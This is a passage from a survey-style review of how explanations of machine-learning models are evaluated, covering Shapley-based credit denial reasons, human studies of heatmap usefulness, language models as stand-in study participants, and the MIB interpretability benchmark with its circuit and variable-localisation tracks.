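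The argument is convincing for the measures it covers, but the framework admits only measures that judge an explanation by the model's scores on original and altered inputs. No choice of comparisons would satisfy someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether the replacement value is part of the claim or part of the method of testing it. The answer may vary, since replacing a factor with an approved applicant's value changes the question, while filling in a pixel more realistically may only reduce error.

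### The Wells Fargo procedure

To see how far an application can settle these choices, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the denied applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve:

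1. The lender picks the reference applicant.
2. It combines closely related measures, such as card balances and total debt, into one factor.
3. It calculates each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by switching factors from the reference applicant's values to the denied applicant's.
4. The factors with the largest Shapley values become the reasons.

If the model is a weighted sum, each factor's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the two applicants on that factor, much as in the example of $2a + b$. The CFPB's two example methods suit models like this, where every factor has its own score. Neither covers an "or" like the one in the worked example, where balances and debt share a single penalty.

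Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with simulated credit card customers and a cutoff of 25% for the predicted risk of default. One applicant has a risk of 29.4%. The procedure attributes 59% of the difference from the reference applicant to the age of their credit history and 36% to recent credit inquiries, so the notice would list these as the reasons.

#### Choosing the reference applicant

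In that illustration, the reference applicant is at the 75th percentile on every measure and has a predicted risk of only 1.6%. The denied applicant's log-odds are 3.24 higher than the reference applicant's but only 0.22 above the cutoff. So about 93% of the difference that the procedure divides up is the gap between an excellent applicant and a barely acceptable one, which has little to do with why this application failed.

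Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short. The CFPB's first example also uses applicants who just passed. The procedure allows such a reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point on the boundary between approval and denial. They point out, however, that the boundary is an estimate and that a reference that differs for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

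The legal support for using a reference near the cutoff is weaker than the practical case, because the CFPB's second example compares the applicant with everyone who applied. A lender may use a reference near the cutoff, but the regulation doesn't require it.

Even with references near the cutoff, the explanation can depend on which applicants are chosen. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 50 reference applicants from those who had just passed: at random, or by taking those the model treated as most similar to the denied applicant. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of denied applicants in a simulation. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only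 about 7%.

They describe one applicant who used 53% of the available card credit and had a payment more than 90 days late:

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of card credit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a payment at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

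Compared with the random group, the applicant stands out for late payments. The similar applicants had all paid late too, so compared with them, the applicant stands out for heavy card use. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, but the 32% comes from all 400 denied applicants in each of five simulated datasets. The random group is closer to the average that the CFPB describes. Whether a comparison with similar applicants gives "substantially similar" results is a legal question, and the official interpretation doesn't define how similar the results must be.

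#### Dividing joint effects

The law offers even less guidance on factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 on their own, and inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the record of card use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

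This is a reason not to split joint effects if the notice should help people find errors. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the worked example, where correcting only the balances or only the debt changes nothing, although together they account for most of the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't determine how to rank joint effects. They leave that choice unresolved, and they leave the procedure's scoring rule and its way of combining results for future work.

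Grouping measures can remove some conflicts. If the lender treats balances and total debt as one factor called "debt", removing it lowers the model's output by 0.5, and keeping only it leaves an output of 0.6. Debt then scores better than short history on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Nair and colleagues recommend grouping because strongly correlated measures rarely change separately, and swapping only one can create an applicant unlike any in the data. But grouping also makes the reason vaguer. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a lender can't tell from a group's large contribution which of its measures the notice should name.

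Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the score, but the cutoff also matters. If the lender in the worked example refuses scores above 0.7, a longer history would lower the applicant's score to 0.6 and win approval. With a cutoff of 0.5, a longer history wouldn't be enough, but reducing both balances and debt would lower the score to 0.4. A notice meant to help the applicant qualify should therefore name history in the first case and debt in the second, even though the model and the application are the same.

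### The same explanation in a clinic

Shanklin and colleagues also mention a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Suppose the model reached that diagnosis with the same arithmetic as in the credit example. Two blood markers replace balances and debt, and the type of scanner the hospital used, which is medically irrelevant, replaces the short history.

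Comprehensiveness would now select the scanner as the single reason. A clinician who saw only that reason might reject the diagnosis, although either blood marker alone supports it with a score of 0.6. Sufficiency would select a blood marker, and the clinician wouldn't learn that the scanner had added 0.3. Naming one factor may be acceptable for a loan applicant looking for something to correct, but the clinician needs to see both kinds of evidence.

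Other standards for explanations also differ between lending and medicine. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long, but a clinician needs to know whether a marker was too high or too low. The natural comparison for a diagnosis might be a patient with a different disease, and there is no reason to prefer factors the patient can change.

### A benchmark for each application

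One reply is that if credit and medicine need different tests, researchers could build a benchmark for each. They could decide in advance which claim to test, which comparisons to make and how to combine the results.

Part of this is feasible now for credit. On models with known formulas, like those in XAI-Units, a benchmark could fail any method that lists a factor the model doesn't score, or that omits a factor that is the leading reason under every reasonable reference. The law supports both tests. Where the permitted methods give different answers, the benchmark could accept several, as researchers have done for ImageNet pictures with more than one plausible label.

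To produce a full ranking, the designers would have to choose the reference group, how to group factors and how to treat joint effects, all of which the law leaves to lenders. Sudjianto and Burakov's result suggests that the choice of reference group alone could change the correct leading reason for about a third of applicants.

Researchers who study credit explanations don't agree on what to check. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) evaluates denial letters written by language models. It calls one letter "fully faithful" because the letter gives the right predicted probability and scores 100% on the accuracy of its values, signs and ranks. These checks appear to test whether the letter correctly reports a SHAP explanation. If so, a letter could pass them all even if the SHAP explanation used an unsuitable reference.

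*ERASER*, a benchmark for a single field, put seven text datasets into a common format, with supporting passages marked by people, and gave researchers shared metrics. But it still treated the measurement of faithfulness as a subject for further research, and its fixed metrics proved easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a step that detects when the test has removed part of the text, so that the model can respond differently. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's predictive score stayed at 58.2. A lender controls both its model and its explanation method, so it could game a credit benchmark with fixed metrics in the same way.

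Even a well-protected benchmark for credit would give results that don't transfer to other applications. Suppose one explanation method always finds factors that are enough for a high score, and another finds factors whose removal lowers the score. The first could rank higher on a credit benchmark and the second on a medical one, with both rankings correct. Developers would get a separate result for each application, like a row in the table of tasks and methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, and no overall winner.

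Researchers would also lose a way to check one benchmark against another. When ImageNot ranked image classifiers in the same order as ImageNet, the agreement was evidence that both benchmarks were sound, and a reversal would have been a warning. If a credit benchmark and a medical benchmark ranked explanation methods in opposite orders, one benchmark could be faulty, or the two could be testing different claims. To find faults, researchers would have to repeat each benchmark within its own application, for example with models and applicants from several lenders.

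## Human studies: whether metrics predict usefulness to people

Loan applicants and clinicians need explanations they can use, but researchers compute metrics such as comprehensiveness and deletion scores without involving users. Choosing an explanation method by its score therefore assumes that a better score means a more useful explanation. To test this assumption, researchers have to give people explanations and measure how well they perform with them.

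In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues measured how useful explanations were to 1,150 people from Mechanical Turk. They reasoned that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim would call the study human-grounded evaluation, because lay people do a simplified task.

### Guessing what the classifier will answer

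Each participant went through three rounds, and each round had two steps:

1. The participant studies five pictures, each with the classifier's answer and a heatmap.
2. The participant sees seven new pictures without heatmaps and guesses the classifier's answer to each. The five study pictures stay available for reference.

The second step leaves out the heatmaps because they could reveal the classifier's answer. For example, a method that put a dot in the corner of every picture classified as "wolf" would let people guess perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

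Each task had eight groups of participants. Six groups each studied heatmaps from a different method, and one studied the pictures and answers alone. As a control, the last group studied maps of eye-catching regions made without the classifier, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues excluded people who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check. This left 723 people, about 30 per group in each task.

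They scored each method by comparing its group with the group that saw no heatmaps:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{share of correct guesses after studying heatmaps}}{\text{share of correct guesses after studying none}}$$

The final score combines this ratio over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. The three tasks were:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relies on the background, such as snow or grass, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues trained.
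- Leaves: the classifier separates two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants have to notice veins or edges.
- Foxes: a network trained on ImageNet often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

In both animal tasks the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so a participant who simply named the animal would score about 50%. In the results below, an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no heatmaps:

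| Heatmaps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves. By the last round, people who had studied its heatmaps correctly guessed 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Saliency tied for last among the six methods on that task but for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps like Grad-CAM's suit a classifier that relies on a whole background, while Saliency's fine detail suits one that relies on leaf veins.

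The ranking for leaves is uncertain because five methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13, with only about 30 people in each group. It is more certain that Grad-CAM's large lead disappeared. The three tasks also used different data and classifiers, so the change can't be attributed to the task alone.

No method helped with the foxes. A heatmap can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it responded to their length, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked, and found that methods generally helped less when the regions were more similar. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because integrated gradients still helped people on leaves, where its similarity was 0.411, at least as high as that of any method on foxes.

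### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the same methods and found that faithfulness scores were weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. Some of the least useful methods had among the highest faithfulness scores. Two other faithfulness metrics predicted usefulness no better.

This may mean that faithful explanations don't help people much, or that the deletion test doesn't measure faithfulness. The second interpretation is plausible because random heatmaps can score well on the test. The comparison is also based on only six methods and two tasks in which at least one of them helped.

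Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance how correct each explanation would be. They drew wavy lines, each with a peak or dip that determined its class, placed at random and disguised by other bumps. A heatmap highlighted a stretch of the line as the reason for a simulated AI's decision. For one group of participants, the highlight covered the peak or dip completely. For the other three groups, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped.

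The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more. They could see the heatmaps throughout, because a heatmap showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a dip. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
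| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correct explanations did help, so the weak relationship in the earlier study doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. But even with perfect heatmaps, 28 of the 51 participants got fewer than 80% of the predictions right. Below 70% overlap, making the heatmap worse had no meaningful effect. A metric could therefore rank two poor methods correctly even if the difference between them doesn't matter to users.

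This was a simple artificial task without a real model. Baer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods on photographs. Which method came out best depended on whether the methods were judged by people's ratings, tests of people's understanding or automatic metrics.

### Why people can't be reused like a test set

ImageNet's organisers paid for labels once, and researchers can reuse the test set at almost no cost because testing a classifier doesn't change the images. Participants in human studies are harder to reuse, because someone who has learned that a classifier relies on snow will still know it when they see the next method's heatmaps.

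Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment because its participants saw the same inputs first without explanations and then with them, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. Using separate groups avoids this, but every new method then needs about 30 new people per task. Lay participants are affordable at roughly $50 per method and task, but doctors or loan officers would cost far more.

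Using separate groups also makes comparisons less precise, because people differ in ability as well as in which heatmaps they saw. With about 50 people per group, Baer and colleagues could not tell whether 85% overlap was worse than 100%. They estimated a loss of 6.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. By contrast, Recht and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy to within about one point using 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

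Results from one group of people may not apply to another. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert, and their scores don't take expertise into account. Results also depend on the interface. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, cite an experiment in which the words people marked as relevant in a text changed greatly depending on whether they could mark several at once. For the animal survey that Stefanowski describes, Frackowiak redrew the heatmaps in a uniform style with coloured outlines, so respondents were judging her design as well as the methods.

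### How rarely researchers test people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. A narrower search that also required a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" left 253. Three people scored each of these papers, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of their method with people.

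The 0.7% figure is 128 out of all 18,254 papers, many of which may never have claimed to help a human user. Among the 237 papers whose abstracts mentioned human testing or feedback, the share was 54%.

The search probably missed many studies. Its list of phrases doesn't include "user study", so it would miss an abstract that used only that term. It also left out reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of the conference papers they reviewed. The share for the whole field is therefore probably well above 0.7%, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would mean a true share of only 7%.

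Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones.

### The case against a single score

Some leaderboards for language systems score explanations automatically. In HotpotQA, a system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, a single number for how well their answers and supporting sentences match the ones people marked as correct beforehand.

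Schuff and colleagues showed the output of 15 systems to 75 crowdworkers, five per system. Ten of the systems were real leaderboard entries, and five were artificial, including one that returned the marked answers and sentences. That system gets a perfect score on the leaderboard, but people rated it less usable than seven of the real entries. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5.

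The scores for answers matched human ratings better than the scores for explanations did. In a statistical analysis of which measures rise and fall together, the answer scores grouped with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct, but no explanation score grouped with a particular human rating. Yang and colleagues' contrast between evaluating models and evaluating explanations therefore appears within this one benchmark, even though it has an answer key for both.

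Schuff and colleagues also found that joint F1 predicted human ratings less well over time. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. The evidence is limited because the ten real systems span several years, with only a few in each period. With five raters per system, noise could also explain some of the low correlations.

Their alternative is a leaderboard with several scores and no weights. A system shares first place unless another system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Repeating the comparison without the first-place systems gives second place, and so on. This avoids the arbitrary weights in a combined score like the one Yang and colleagues proposed, but it may leave many systems tied. On the human ratings, eight of the 15 systems tied for first, including one that gave random answers alongside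 the marked sentences.

### Standard tasks and questionnaires

Human studies would at least be easier to compare if all researchers used the same task and questionnaire. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a standard prediction task carry over to real decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given level. It explained its judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it recognised.

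In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. In the other, 65 people made their own decision with the AI's advice and explanations:

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

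In the prediction task, people performed no differently with either explanation. People making real decisions caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals than when shown a list of ingredients, but they preferred the list. Their overall accuracy didn't differ, so the advantage was limited to cases where the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can accept the advice without thinking about it.

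A questionnaire is easy to standardise, but it mostly measures how people feel about an explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen used a chess-teaching assistant in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) and concluded that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. In the experiment with wavy lines, 37% of the people shown the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to chance.

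Baer and colleagues adapted their rating questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is widely used but lacks psychometric validation. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with correct predictions (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were perfect. With less accurate heatmaps, which are more likely to mislead people, most of the correlations were close to zero.

A shared task is useful because it makes studies comparable, but its results apply only to that task. A shared questionnaire can help show which explanations people will accept, which matters because they may ignore a helpful explanation they dislike.

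### Language models as stand-in participants

Language models could remove the need to recruit people, because a researcher can start each trial with a model that has no memory of the last one. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied with the model and settings.

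Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended this to 14 models and adaptations of five human studies. For four of the studies, they compared the models' ranking of explanations with the human ranking, using Spearman correlation:

| Purpose of the explanations | Kinds compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to predict outcomes | 3 | 0.71 |
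| Helping people decide when to rely on a model | 3 | 0.67 |
| Helping health workers improve a model | 3 | 0.57 |

The fifth study asked whether rejected loan applicants would make the changes suggested to them. Its figure of 0.51 measures how strongly the models preferred smaller changes, which people also tended to prefer. It does not measure agreement with a human ranking, but the overall average of 0.65 includes it.

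These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because three explanations have only six possible orders. Half of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a model that ranked at random would reach 0.5 half the time. Exact matches are a stricter test. Of the 14 models, eight matched the human order exactly for teaching, six for improving a model and four for reliance. Chance would give two or three matches for each, so the models have some ability to predict the human order, but a researcher who relied on one of them would often get the wrong order. Two recent Claude models had a correlation of −0.50 on improving a model.

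Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a stand-in is sure to rank two explanations correctly. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the stand-in's error, meaning its own score minus $\mu_i$. The order is right whenever

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 65% with explanation A and 60% with explanation B. A stand-in for people that scores 20 points higher than they do with both explanations still scores higher with A. If it scores 12 points higher than people with A and 20 points higher with B, it gets 77% and 80%, so B wrongly appears more useful.

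Stand-ins are therefore most reliable when explanations differ greatly in how much they help people. A benchmark of heatmap methods often has to separate close competitors, such as the five that scored between 1.10 and 1.13 on leaves. Researchers also can't tell whether explanations differ that much without running a study with people.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found larger errors when they repeated a study of how often people rely on an AI's answer, using open models in place of the people. The best model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as maths and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas Wang and Hu would expect a repeat with people to be off by about 3.5.

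Capable models also need less help than people do. When Kenny and colleagues tried a text version of the reliance study, the models scored so well unaided that explanations could add little. This will probably happen more often with stronger models. For now, Kenny and colleagues recommend using stand-ins alongside existing metrics to draw up a shortlist to test with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language-model judges for its prediction task, so researchers can compare the two directly.

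## MIB: a shared benchmark for explanations of model internals

Heatmaps and credit denial notices explain a model in terms of its inputs, such as pixels or a short credit history. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model in terms of the internal parts that carry out a computation. Researchers can read and change any number inside a network, so they can test these explanations without recruiting people.

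An activation is a number that part of the network produces while processing an input. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that performs a particular task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a mix of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept.

One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, continues with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's attention heads, which are parts that move information between words. Programs can now search for circuits automatically, but *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out that each method has its own code and file format, so researchers have to write custom software to compare two of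 them.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues addressed this problem in *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has two tracks, one for finding the circuit that performs a task and one for finding where a model stores a variable. Both tracks use four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.
- Arithmetic: adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
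- Multiple choice: questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just called brown.
- ARC: school science questions, in an easy and a hard set.

The second track adds RAVEL, a set of facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, the largest, with about 8 billion parameters. MIB uses a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload the results, which the organisers score on a private test set, as in the holdout method.

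### How MIB scores a circuit

A circuit's score comes from a deletion test on the model's parts:

1. The method ranks the connections in the model by importance. The top 0.1% form the smallest circuit and the top 50% form the largest, with nine sizes in all.
2. The evaluator runs the model on a prompt, but replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from a paired prompt that has a different answer. For example, the paired prompt might exchange the names, so that "John" becomes correct.
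3. The evaluator measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer to the other one.

If $m$ is the strength of that preference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(\emptyset)$ is the preference after the evaluator has replaced everything. If the full model scores 4, the fully replaced model −4 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

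Mueller and colleagues noticed that people mean two different things by a good circuit. Some want the parts that help the model do the task well, and others want the smallest set of parts that behaves exactly like the model, mistakes included. MIB therefore has two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so zero is best. Here are two hypothetical methods, with three circuit sizes weighted equally:

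| | Small | Medium | Large | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Method B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Method B's circuits give the right answer a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, because they leave out parts of the model that push its output toward the wrong answer. B therefore scores better on CPR and worse on CMD.

This also happens with real methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its method with a rival on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. The rival had a higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the model itself. But the rival's average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for the new method. Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores test different claims, and MIB sensibly reports them separately.

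### Which circuit methods won

In the original comparison, the best methods were mostly versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much replacing the activation passing along each connection would change the output. EAP-IG improves the estimate with integrated gradients, a technique also used to produce heatmaps.

MIB also includes a fifth model, from a collection called InterpBench, which researchers trained to contain a circuit they had chosen in advance. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results that include these:

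| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | ARC hard set, Llama-3.1 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, paired prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

All the methods do far better than random, unlike heatmaps in some deletion tests. The second and third rows are versions of EAP that assume different replacement values, either an average activation or one from the paired prompt. The version that assumes paired prompts has the better CMD on every ordinary model and task compared, but MIB's test also uses paired prompts, which gives that version a built-in advantage. On the planted circuit, where the score doesn't depend on a replacement value, the version that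 assumes an average did slightly better. But this is only one model, and the gap of 0.05 may be noise, since the random ranking missed its expected score of 0.5 by about as much.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with inputs. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

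How well a method did also depended on the model. A third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. The comparison has many gaps, since some entries covered only three of the eleven columns for ordinary models.

The leaderboard was still open when Arad and colleagues reported in November 2025, and researchers have kept using MIB in 2026. Newer efforts mostly add to it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit but not whether it can explain what the circuit's parts do, and proposes a benchmark for such explanations. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announces a special track on reproducibility and reliability.

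### Finding where a model stores a variable

The second track starts from a description of how a model might solve a task. For addition, the description includes a variable for carrying the one. A submission names the activations, or some transformation of them, that are supposed to hold this variable.

To test the claim, the evaluator runs the model on 13 + 25, which involves no carry, and on 17 + 28, which requires carrying a one. The evaluator then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 48 instead of 38. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

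The best of the original methods was generally distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn which directions among the activations hold the variable. MIB compares it with selecting individual numbers from the activations, which it calls neurons, and with selecting SAE features. As a baseline, the evaluator swaps all the activations at that point in the model. These are some of the scores, averaged over layers:

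| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | Gemma-2 | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| Position of that answer in the list | Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying the one | Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features scored 1 to 12 points below neurons in all twelve comparisons that Arad and colleagues report. Mueller and colleagues mention one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where SAE features scored 72 and neurons 71 at the best layer. The lower scores are disappointing because SAEs are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together.

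In the 2025 competition, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear steps. On the cities task with Llama-3.1, the simpler of the team's two methods scored 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS.

### When the description may be wrong

The carry variable comes from the way children learn to add on paper, and the model may add differently. *Arithmetic without Algorithms*, a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues that Arad and colleagues cite, argues that language models solve maths with "a bag of heuristics". If so, even a perfect method should fail to find a carry variable. The score of 54 for DAS could mean that DAS works poorly or that Llama-3.1 doesn't reliably carry the one, and the benchmark can't show which.

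A high score can also be misleading. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain, because the method learns to compute it. They ask for more checks before anyone concludes that the competition's winners found variables the models use. The simpler winner did about as well as the more flexible one, which is some reassurance.

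MIB removes several suspected causes of disagreement by fixing the tasks, models, metrics and form of submission. Its second track can rank methods by how well they find a given variable, but only if the researchers' description matches what the model does. The circuit track needs no such description, but it depends on the choice of paired prompts and what counts as a part.

### Circuits planted in small models

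Researchers know the right answer for a planted circuit because they trained the model to contain it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten InterpBench models to test whether better circuits get higher faithfulness scores. It also used four tasks, including IOI, for which researchers had already studied the circuits in ordinary language models.

They made many circuits of the same size by swapping some of the known circuit's parts for parts outside it. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts, with activations from other prompts in place of the missing parts. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one that matched the model's answers more often had lower faithfulness.

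The replacement value had a large effect. When missing activations were set to zero in one of the planted models, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons. Those higher-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average, so a method that had found the planted circuit would have ranked below methods that had found much worse ones.

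With activations from other prompts, which is closer to what MIB does, the planted circuit lost in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any of the ten models, and the answers then differed by less than half a point. Choosing between two imperfect circuits was harder. Among circuits that four real search methods found in the ordinary language models, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Random guessing would misrank about half, so faithfulness is informative but often wrong.

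Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the evaluator replacing everything around the circuit, which forces it to run under unfamiliar conditions. Deletion tests on photographs have the same weakness. When the researchers restored some of the original activations in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

Their second score isn't ground truth either, since it also replaces part of the model. It counts matching answers, while faithfulness compares probabilities, so some conflicts between the scores may arise because they measure different things. A circuit could also match all of the model's answers while computing them differently.

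It is unclear how far results on planted circuits apply to large models. Researchers design a planted circuit to do one job, but a language model trained on ordinary text may have several redundant routes for the same task. A circuit containing only one of those routes could get a perfect faithfulness score and miss the others, just as a film review's score could stay high without "dreadful" because "awful" is still there. The hand-built networks in XAI-Units had a similar limitation, and methods ranked differently on trained networks.

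### Different explanations, different measures

SAEs and circuits both describe a model's internals, but researchers score them on different qualities. An SAE should reconstruct the original activations accurately while using few features at a time, whereas a circuit should be faithful while containing few parts.

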